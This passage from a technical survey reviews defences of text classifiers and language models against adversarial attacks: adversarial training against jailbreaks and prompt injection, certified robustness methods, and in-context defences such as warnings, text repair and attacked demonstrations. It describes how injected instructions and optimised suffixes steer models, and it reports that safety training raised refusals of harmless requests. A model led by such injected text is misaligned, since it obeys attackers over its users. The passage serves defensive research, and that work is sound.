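They strengthened this network in two ways. They added a language model's paraphrases of the malicious sentences to the training data, and they perturbed the vectors directly with a single gradient step. The step used only the signs of the gradient and changed each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. In the two-number example, a step of 0.3 per coordinate would move "perfect" to (0.5, 0.2).

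The researchers then attacked the agent with injected text that a program had optimised against each defence. Both kinds of training lowered the attack success rate. They also harmed the agent's ordinary work to nearly the same degree, though training on paraphrases usually did slightly less harm. Training on perturbations that matched no known text therefore worked almost as well as training on real sentences.

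This may have worked better than the password task because each vector represents a whole sentence, and a good encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A small region around a malicious sentence is therefore likely to contain real paraphrases of it, whereas a small region around a token's embedding may contain no other token. The paraphrases used for training were also a weak form of text-based training, since the researchers did not optimise them against the detector.

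### Mixed evidence from generative models

Most recent work on continuous training aims to prevent generative models from giving harmful answers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier should keep its label when an edit preserves the meaning, whereas a generative model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt means. Prompts used to train a generative model therefore don't have to preserve the meaning of an original. Because of this difference, results for generative models are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

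Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, combined continuous perturbations with real text. They first rephrase a harmful request and then perturb the embeddings of the new wording. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of $x$, the model trains on points in

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

This places a ball around each of several wordings instead of one ball around the original. The table shows attack success rates against Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. In the last column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of seven tests, including the plain request, produced a harmful answer.

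| Training | Rephrased requests | GCG suffixes | At least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Rephrased text only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| One or the other in each batch | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Perturbations of rephrased text | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| The same, with GCG suffixes added | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

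Continuous training protected the model fairly well against gibberish suffixes, and training on rephrased text protected it against rephrasing. Neither was enough alone, but simply alternating between them provided most of the missing protection. Adding GCG suffixes to the training lowered the attack success rate further, but Dékány and colleagues considered the eightfold increase in computation too large. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 requests, so the difference between 15.0% and 22.5% may be three requests.

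The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble harmful ones, the Zephyr model scored 98.8% undefended, 50.0% after continuous training and 74.0% after the mixed training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the mixed training scored 40.0%, lower than the 48.4% for continuous training alone.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train generative models to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions hidden in documents. They tried optimising the input embeddings because it was faster than searching for text, but did not find it effective. Instead, they had one language model propose injected instructions and another score them, making 240 attempts per training example. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors.

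The resulting model followed injected instructions in 10.5% of cases on average across three adaptive attacks. The average was 89.6% for an earlier defence trained on fixed injections, even though only 1.8% of fixed attacks succeeded against it. Chen and colleagues changed the loss function as well as the training attacks, so the better attacks account for only part of the improvement. The embedding method may have failed for the same reason as in the password task, since an injected instruction adds a whole passage, which small changes to existing tokens do not imitate.

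Hu and colleagues explain more generally why models fail after continuous training. They distinguish errors caused by a weak inner attack, which misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt, from errors caused by a training set that covers too little of the language people use. Continuous training mainly reduces the first kind. A request in the past tense or in another language can lie far from every training prompt, so the model may still answer it.

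To improve coverage, they use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. For each harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best on the target model and train on continuous perturbations of these. They also prove a bound on the remaining gap:

$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}} \rvert \le 2M\eta$$

$R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss over real prompts, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average over generated ones. $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\eta$ measures how far the distribution of generated prompts is from that of real ones. If $M$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.02, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. The bound is useful only if the generator is accurate, and $\eta$ is hard to measure for real language.

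The same gap can affect classifiers. A ball around "Perfect performance by the actor" is unlikely to cover "You forget that he is acting", although both praise the actor. Developers could generate more reviews in the same way, but they would have to check that each has the intended label.

### Why perturbed embeddings can protect against real inputs

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) present what they call the first theoretical analysis of continuous adversarial training on language models. They study a simplified transformer without softmax, which has to predict a linear function's output for a new input from example input-output pairs in its prompt. During training, the attacker may move each example's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last few examples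 before the model embeds them.

Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error under this test attack. The limit falls as the training radius grows, and it also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If the largest singular value is $\sigma$, an input change of length $\rho$ moves the embedding by at most $\sigma\rho$. With a training radius of 0.3 and $\sigma = 2$, an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.2, which is within the radius. With $\sigma = 5$, the same length of change can move it by 0.5, which is larger than any perturbation used in training.

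The limit is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of these values to the training loss. In tests on six generative models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with ordinary continuous training.

The theory explains how protection against changes to embeddings can also protect against changes to inputs, but it treats inputs as lists of numbers that an attacker can change by any small amount. The proof therefore doesn't cover text, where a single substitution or added token can move the model's input well outside the region used in training.

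## Certified defences that cover every allowed substitution

A certified defence has to cover every allowed substitution, but there are far too many edited texts to check individually. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10^31 variants per film review and a maximum of 10^271. They therefore calculated a lower bound on the correct label's score that holds whichever allowed words the attacker picks.

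If the classifier would still choose the correct label at this bound, it gives every variant that label. If not, the text may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack remains an upper limit.

A simpler idea is to give each word and its synonyms the same embedding, so that no swap changes the input. This is impractical because synonyms form chains, and every word in a chain would need the same embedding. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 19,122 words would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Chains of shared typos caused a similar problem for robust encodings.

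### Drawing a box around the synonyms

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. It starts with the smallest box around each word's substitution set. For the word at position $i$, this box runs along coordinate $j$ from

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j \quad \text{to} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

where $S_i$ is the substitution set and $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$.

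The two-word review "perfect acting" has one box for each word. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "perfect" was at (0.2, 0.5), "spotless" at (0.6, 0.1) and "flawless" at (0.1, 0.2), so their box runs from 0.1 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If "acting" is at (0.4, 0.3) and its only alternative, "performance", is at (0.5, 0.1), their box runs from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0.3.

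A linear classifier adds the first number of each word to twice the second, sums the results and subtracts 0.8. A total above zero means "positive". The original review scores 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.4. Both weights are positive, so the lowest score in each box is at its lower corner:

- The corner (0.1, 0.1) of the first box contributes 0.3.
- The corner (0.4, 0.1) of the second box contributes 0.6.

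The bound is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the classifier labels all six possible reviews positive. The lowest-scoring review, "flawless performance", scores 0.4. The bound is lower because neither corner is the embedding of a word. If the classifier subtracted 1.0 instead of 0.8, the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, although "flawless performance" would still score 0.2.

For a linear classifier, it would be just as easy to pick the worst word at each position. Boxes become useful in networks with several layers, because each layer can turn intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs. A linear step with weights $a$ and constant $b$ gives the interval

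$$a^{\top}\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a|^{\top}\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

For ReLU, the defender only needs to apply the function to both ends of the interval. To multiply two intervals, the defender computes the four products of their ends. After the last layer, the defender checks whether the correct label still wins with its lowest possible score. Certifying 1,000 film reviews this way took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

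### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Intervals don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose a value $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one layer copies it into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives −1 to 1, because it allows one copy to be 0 while the other is 1. The layer after that starts from this wider interval and may widen it again.

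The method therefore suited small networks. Jia and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks, LSTMs and models that average word vectors. They attribute the weaker results of LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to the long chains of calculation in such networks. BERT is harder to certify because it has twelve layers and its attention mechanism multiplies many uncertain values together. It also uses subword tokens, while the method needs one vector per word.

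Even small networks need special training. Jia and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the loss,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, U(\theta, x, y)$$

where $U$ is the bound from the intervals and $\kappa$ sets its weight. They started with shrunken boxes and enlarged them gradually. The network also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fitted into tighter boxes. Without this last step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews used for development. One pass over the training data took two to four times as long as usual.

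These are their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews. The attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight similar words, as long as the result was not much less probable under a language model.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random variants of each text added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper bound on the loss | 75.0% | 74.2% |

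The true robust accuracy of the network in the second row could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. In the last row, the limits are less than one percentage point apart, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The certified network classified only 86% of its training texts correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were much smaller than current LLM classifiers.

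### Voting over random substitutions

SAFER, a 2020 method by Ye and colleagues, uses randomised smoothing instead of intervals. Smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with BERT. The defender makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces the words in each copy with related words, classifies every copy, and takes the most common label as the answer.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between lists of related words, each with up to 100 words. If an attacker changes "perfect" to "flawless", the defender draws at random from the list for "flawless" instead of the list for "perfect", but most words may be on both lists. If both lists have 100 words and share 98, a draw from either has a 98% chance of being a shared word, and each shared word is equally likely under both lists.

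Let $q_1, \dots, q_R$ be the overlaps for the $R$ words where an attacker could reduce the overlap most. The chance that all these draws are shared words is the product of the overlaps. When they are, the copies of the attacked text are distributed exactly like copies of the original. An attack can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j$$

The correct label can lose this much and the runner-up can gain as much. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their shares on the original text, no allowed attack changes the result as long as

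$$p_A - p_B > 2q_X$$

Suppose 90% of the copies of a 20-word sentence get the label "positive" and 10% get "negative", a lead of 0.80. With an overlap of 98% at every position, $q_X$ is 0.33 even if the attacker changes all 20 words. The sentence passes because its lead is larger than twice $q_X$, about 0.66. A 40-word sentence with the same votes would need a lead above 1.11, which is impossible because the lead cannot exceed 1. Long reviews can still pass because a word with fewer than 100 related words shares its entire list with its synonyms, so swapping it has no effect on the vote.

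There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Ye and colleagues estimated the shares from 5,000 random copies. They subtracted a margin for sampling error, about 0.046 with two labels, to limit the chance of wrongly certifying a text to 1%. This limit applies to each text, so up to about ten of 1,000 non-robust texts could receive a false certificate. At 1,000 model calls per second, each certificate takes five seconds.

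On film reviews, BERT with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even if the attacker could replace every word with a listed synonym. Undefended BERT classified 91% of clean reviews correctly, but only 20.1% when TextFooler attacked. With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% and interval bounds certified 79.74%. On Amazon product reviews with five labels, SAFER certified only 24.92% and interval bounds 14.00%.

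The lists can be too short or too long. With up to 20 words per list, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on film reviews was only 65.58%, because the lists overlapped too little. With up to 1,000 words per list, its clean accuracy fell from about 88% to 67.54%, because the random copies no longer resembled the original. These results are also dated, although later defences still use the same voting principle.

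### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Boxes and synonym lists assume that a text keeps the same number of words. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) drop this assumption for character edits. They calculate a limit $G$ on how much one edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by $g$, the number of edits that can't change the label is at least

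$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

With a lead of 2.5 and a limit of 1, the certificate covers two edits. The limit, $G$, is the product of the limits for the individual layers. Layers inside the network process vectors rather than characters, so their limits are based on a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Ordinary training gives a $G$ far too large to certify anything, so the method divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

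The table shows their results for a convolutional network that reads characters and sorts news by topic. Its accuracy on clean texts was 74.80%.

| Edits allowed | Accuracy under the Charmer attack | Accuracy when every variant is checked | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | too slow to compute | 13.93% |

For a single edit, the method fails to certify more than a third of the texts that are robust. But it takes about a hundredth of a second per text, while checking every variant takes 29 seconds. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. On film-review sentences, the certifiable networks labelled 63% to 67% of clean texts correctly, compared with 86% to 89% for networks given ordinary training.

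This method does not yet work for BERT or newer language models. Their tokenisers merge characters before the network reads them, and their attention layers have no fixed limit on how much a small input change can alter the output.

Voting can cover insertions and deletions in larger models if the defender deletes random words instead of replacing them. Suppose the defender deletes each word in each copy independently with a probability of 90%. An inserted word then disappears from 90% of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original text. The same reasoning applies to removed and replaced words. With a deletion rate of $p$ and $r$ word edits, a label's vote share can change by at most $1 - p^r$, which is 27 percentage points for three edits at a 90% deletion rate.

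A fixed deletion rate leaves too few words in short texts and more than necessary in long ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate for longer texts. On Yelp business reviews, which average 134 words, it keeps about 13 words of any review of average length or longer. Shorter reviews still have a 90% deletion rate, so a 20-word review keeps only about two words.

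The defender classifies 1,000 copies to choose a label and 4,000 to certify it, with a 5% chance of error. Fine-tuned RoBERTa predicted the correct star rating, out of five, for 69.25% of the Yelp reviews without smoothing and 56.98% with it. The certificate covered 0.99 word edits on average, up from 0.75 with a fixed rate. This average counts misclassified reviews as zero, and the average for correctly classified reviews was about 1.7.

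Huang and colleagues also report that, at the median, their certificates cover up to 10^30 times as many texts as earlier ones. This corresponds to only four or five more edits, because in a review of 134 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

### Certificates for large language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, adapt voting to prompted models. A language model first ranks the words of a text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The defender replaces random words in this shortened text with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning and lets only the largest group vote. If each copy keeps $s$ of $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$, the stated limit on the change in a label's vote share is

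$$\gamma\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word. It is 20% if the text has ten words, the copy keeps two and the attacker changes one. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents the stability of the replacement step. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a larger certificate, so the proof is only as reliable as this value. Unlike a blank, a synonym also depends on the word it replaces.

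Wang and colleagues report larger certificates and less computation than earlier methods. However, their certificates count changes to the shortened text, and an edit to the full text could also affect which words the language model keeps.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors built by prompting GPT-4o and other models to decide whether a request is harmful. One version masks each token at random with probability $\beta$. If the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the masked copies, then after the attacker has changed $d$ tokens it still flags at least

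$$p_A - (1-\beta^d)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two changed tokens, this subtracts 0.99. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the proof guarantees only that it will flag at least 1% of copies after the attack, so a detector that decides by majority vote would get no certificate. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a request if the detector flags more than about 46 of every million copies.

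Estimating such small shares with 99% confidence takes a million copies per request. On 50 harmful requests, the certificates for GPT-4o covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. At this masking rate and sample size, no certificate could cover more than four changed tokens, even if the detector flagged all million copies.

These results depend on the low threshold. When the researchers raised it to 10% or 50% in a set of representative cases, the average certificate fell to zero. They chose the threshold using ordinary prompts, but acknowledge that this does not give an independent estimate of false alarms. The certificate also does not stop an attacker from making a harmless request look harmful.

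Longer texts were easier to certify in all three studies that counted edits to the full text, probably because they contain more clues to the correct label. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average certificate for Llama 3 8B rose from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens at a masking rate of 25%.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate based on a synonym table covers only the substitutions listed in that table. If the entry for "perfect" contains "flawless" but not "spotless", the proof does not cover "spotless performance by the actor". Ye and colleagues left attacks with unlisted words to future work. Such tables usually omit typos too. Neither SAFER nor the boxes of Jia and colleagues cover added or deleted words.

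Edit-distance certificates cover all these changes, but only a few per text. Rewriting "Perfect performance by the actor" as "You forget that he is acting" takes six word edits, far more than the average certificate for the Yelp reviews covers. A paraphrase can therefore keep the meaning and still fall outside the certificate.

An edit can also fall within the certified limit and still change the correct label. "Terrible performance by the actor" is one word away from the original review. A classifier certified against any single-word edit must label both reviews positive, so on such a short text the certificate guarantees a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

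Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens someone would have to remove from each harmful request before it was no longer harmful. On average, 2.12 tokens could change before that point, so the GPT-4o certificates were already close to the limit. Synonym tables reduce the problem, but only if they leave out swaps such as "pompous" for "powerful".

A deployed classifier handles new texts whose correct labels nobody has checked, so a certificate shows only that its prediction is stable under the allowed substitutions. If a filter mistakes a spam message for ordinary email and that prediction is certified, every allowed variant of the message will also get through.

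## In-context defences

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, which developers often can't do when they reach the model through another company's service. In-context defences leave the weights unchanged. A prompted classifier chooses

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p_\theta(y \mid t, D, x)$$

where $t$ is the instruction, $D$ the demonstrations, $x$ the text $\theta$ the weights and $Y$ the set of labels. An in-context defence can add a warning to $t$, repair $x$, put attacked texts into $D$, or have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses $y$.

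### Warning the model

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt such as "The text may contain deliberate misspellings or odd synonyms; judge what the writer meant." This warning doesn't change the attacked text, so "spotless" still reaches the model as the same token, and only the model's interpretation of it can change. In a model that processes text from left to right, a warning before the text can affect the vector of every word in it, while a warning after the text can only affect the answer.

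A warning in the prompt that the text may have been altered doesn't identify which word the attacker changed. The warning may be enough for a visible misspelling such as "beuatiful", but a good synonym swap leaves no visible error. The warning may also lead the model to treat ordinary slang as tampering.

Studnia, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models*, proposed warning prompts, typo correction by a neural model, and a fine-tuning scheme. They report that robustness rose by up to 20%, but that figure covers all three defences, including fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The gain from warnings alone was therefore at most 20% and may have been much smaller.

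McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tested a warning on its own, though with models that read images as well as text. Each image contained a printed insult, and the warning told the model to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text. An attacker with access to the gradients then altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The table shows the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is harder to attack:

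| Model | Adversarial training | After 100 steps, no warning | After 100 steps, warning | After 300 steps, no warning | After 300 steps, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Some | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning made the most robust model much harder to attack but seems to have made the undefended one easier to attack. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the attacks altered pixels rather than words, so the results may not apply to text. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that a warning can replace robustness that the model lacks.

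### Repairing the text first

A developer can also ask a language model to restore the original text and then classify the result. If the repair turns "beuatiful" into "beautiful", the classifier receives the original tokens and the attack has no effect. Unlike fixed cleaning rules, a language model can use the whole sentence to work out what a damaged word was. Moffett and Dhingra (2025) found in *Close or Cloze?* that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 recovered attacked words at least as well as people did, while open models did worse.

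Word swaps are harder to undo. "Spotless" is a correctly spelled word, and nothing in "Spotless performance by the actor" shows that the writer originally chose "perfect".

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, measured this difference. They used the character attack DeepWordBug and the word attack TextFooler on the instruction in the prompt, and left the texts to be classified unaltered. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller Flan-T5 Large, and the tasks were sentiment, grammatical acceptability and whether a passage answers a question. To repair an instruction, the model received a request to undo the damage and a few examples of repairs. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed:

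| Defence | Word swaps | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| One repair | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Up to five repairs in a row | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Up to five repairs by a fine-tuned model | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 13.0% | 3.7% |

A single repair removed about 79% of the loss from typos but only 25% of the loss from word swaps. Averaged over both attacks, it removed 41.7% of the loss, compared with 44.3% for repeated repairs and 59.2% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning helped mostly on word swaps, where a general-purpose model had the least information to work from.

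These results may be too optimistic for attacks on the texts being classified. A model can guess what a strange word in a sentiment classification instruction should be because the instruction has a predictable purpose, whereas a film review can contain almost anything. Developers also write the instruction themselves and can usually prevent attackers from changing it.

The wording of the repair prompt also matters. Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a language model pairs of damaged and undamaged program code and asked it to write the repair prompt. The resulting prompts could work much better than ones people had written. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) also builds its correction prompt from attacked examples, then uses the corrected question to generate a second prompt that guides the model's answer. Its method is for reasoning problems, so the repairer has to restore a question rather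 than an opinion.

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, repaired the classified texts themselves. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, checked each text for odd characters, unusual words, suspicious structure and shifts in meaning. It then produced a cleaned version, which GPT-3.5-turbo classified. The attacked texts came from PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the altered text, with or without examples of earlier attacks. These are the attack success rates:

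| Task | No examples, unrepaired | No examples, repaired | With examples, unrepaired | With examples, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 56.0% | 40.9% | 75.2% | 48.6% |
| Textual entailment | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 10.3% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 21.5% | 18.6% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Average of these tasks | 37.3% | 24.2% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
| Full-length film reviews | 38.7% | 30.1% | not reported | not reported |

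Repair stopped well over half of the successful attacks on entailment but only about a quarter to a third of those on film-review sentences. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. DeepSeek-Reasoner had to understand each text to repair it, and it might have done just as well by classifying the text directly. Guan and colleagues compared their system only with GPT-3.5-turbo without a defence, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the repair and how much from the stronger model.

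### When the repairer chooses the label

One of the repaired reviews describes a sad and touching film, complains about its ending and concludes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "hate" to "love" because the last sentence contradicted the rest of the review. The repair probably restored what the reviewer wrote. But choosing "love" required first classifying the review as positive, which left little for GPT-3.5-turbo to classify. A reviewer who did hate a touching film would get the same correction.

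Guan and colleagues measured attack success, the similarity between repaired and original texts, and people's opinions of the explanations. None of these measures the loss of accuracy on clean text. To measure that, a researcher would have to repair unattacked texts and check whether their labels change.

The explanations are not always reliable either. In one example, the repairer correctly changed "gaol" to "goal" but called the two words homophones, although "gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. It also suggested that the misspelling was meant to get past keyword filters, but nothing in the question, which was about New Year's resolutions, supports this. Two annotators rated the explanations for 40 successful repairs, and at least one of them would have trusted the system on 72.5% of these. Since no failed repairs were included, the ratings don't show whether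 people would notice a bad repair.

In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), the prompt asking a language model to repair the attacked text includes both the wrong label that the attack produced and the correct label. A deployed classifier doesn't have the correct label, since finding it is the classifier's job. Results with this prompt therefore show how well a language model can rewrite a text to match a known label.

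Another defence trains a separate model to rewrite the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, did this with a model called ATINTER. On film-review sentences, the classifier's accuracy under attack was over 4% higher with ATINTER than with the best earlier defence, and its accuracy on clean text fell by only 0.5%, compared with 2.5%. A rewriter trained on sentiment also improved robustness on news topics by more than 10%, so it had learned something about the attacks and not only about film reviews. But this defence needs attacked training data, so it shares some of the limits of adversarial training.

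An attacker who knows about the repair step can target it. In their review of paraphrasing defences, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) mention in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker may find a text whose paraphrase is the harmful text. Guan and colleagues tested texts from an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, not from a search against the repairer and the classifier together. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that non-rigorous evaluations have often held back robustness research, and that the problem has become worse with large language models.

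### Demonstrations of attacked texts

Attacked texts can also serve as demonstrations. The prompt might contain "Spotless performance by the actor" and "A triumph, relentless and beuatiful", both labelled "positive". At best, the model learns the general rule that odd wording doesn't change the sentiment. But it may learn only that these particular words are positive, or pick up a superficial feature that the attacked examples share.

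The most recent results come from *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested prompted classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and illicit advertising. Prompted classifiers have weaknesses of their own because the developer's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model in the same prompt. When one attack exploited this in the toxic-comment classifier, adversarial demonstrations reduced its success rate from 62.2% to 4.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. In the sentiment task, adversarial demonstrations and a warning together removed 97.2% of the same attack's effect.

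These gains are large for a change to a paragraph of text, but they don't show that demonstrations work equally well against synonyms and typos. He, Huang and colleagues found that TextFooler and other conventional attacks rarely succeeded more than a few percent of the time in their tests, so a defence had little to improve. The attacker in these tests could not query the target. With ten queries per text, the surrogate attack described earlier succeeded against prompted models far more often.

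### Retrieving similar examples

A developer can keep a large pool of labelled examples and retrieve the ones most similar to each new text, instead of using the same demonstrations every time. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested this on six classification tasks, mainly using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with eight demonstrations per prompt. They compared random demonstrations with those retrieved by BM25, which looks for shared words, and by SBERT and Instructor, which compare embeddings.

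Retrieval helped a little even without attacked examples in the pool. Averaged over TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the typo attack TextBugger, the attack success rate fell from 59.0% with random demonstrations to 54.1% with demonstrations retrieved by Instructor. The other two retrievers did almost as well. Retrieval probably helped because similar examples give the model more information about the task, so a single misleading word has less effect.

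Retrieval also makes the model depend more on the examples. When the attacker could alter the examples, attack success was about 2% higher with retrieval than without it. For one attack, success rose from 24.1% to between 27.7% and 31.5%, depending on the retriever. This matters if outsiders can add to the pool of examples, for instance when a spam filter collects them from users' reports.

Yu and colleagues then added attacked examples to the pool, a defence they call DARD (demonstration augmentation retrieval defences). They took 7,293 training examples for textual entailment, attacked each in three ways and kept the 16,206 attacked versions that fooled the model. For each new text, the retriever could select from both the original and the attacked examples, but a prompt could include only one version of each example. Without that rule, most of the retrieved examples were versions of the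 same text, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks on the entailment task:

| Retriever | Original examples only | Attacked examples added |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

The reported gain of 15 percentage points is the difference between the best result using attacked examples, from SBERT, and the best result without them, from BM25. When the retriever is kept the same, the gain ranges from 11 to 30 points. SBERT was the worst retriever without attacked examples but the best with them, which suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

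Adversarial fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 60.5% on this task, slightly worse than DARD with SBERT, but the fine-tuned model was more accurate on clean text (77.2% compared with 72.2%). Multiplying each clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a robust accuracy of about 30.5% for fine-tuning and 29.9% for DARD. The two defences were therefore about equally robust, and both were less accurate under attack than random guessing between the two labels, which would be right half the time.

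Yu and colleagues used the same three attacks to build the pool and to test the defence, so the comparison can't show how DARD would handle an attack that wasn't used to build the pool. Llama 2 is also an old model, although most of the attacks still worked on Mistral and Gemma models of similar size when the pool held no attacked examples.

### Why demonstrations have a coverage problem

A set of demonstrations covers only a small part of the perturbation space, as an adversarial training set does, but it covers much less because few examples fit in a prompt. DARD had 16,206 attacked examples to choose from but room for only eight in the prompt. Eight demonstrations can show eight of the ways an attacker might alter a text, and that text is usually not the one the model has to classify.

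During fine-tuning, every example can change the model's weights. A prompted model's weights stay fixed, so an attacked example has no effect unless it is in the current prompt. Retrieval is meant to select the most useful examples, but it selects them by their similarity to a text that the attacker has already altered. BM25, for example, can't match a misspelled word to the correct spelling. If "beautiful" links a review to a useful demonstration, misspelling it may also keep BM25 from retrieving that demonstration.

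A longer context window leaves room for more examples. At 60 tokens each, the whole DARD pool would take about 970,000 tokens, which only the largest context windows could hold, and the model would have to process them for every text. The pool also contains only three kinds of attack. If none of the examples has look-alike letters or invisible characters, adding more of them does not show the model such edits. The model can still generalise from the examples, and this is easier when different attacks share a simple sign, as with the option names in the tests by Khan and P.

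### Longer reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, so it can reconsider its first reading of a word. For the attacked film review, it might write that "spotless" is an unusual way to describe acting but means "without faults", and then choose "positive". The developer doesn't need to know the attack in advance or have a pool of attacked examples.

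Zaremba and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini are harder to attack when they reason more. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7.

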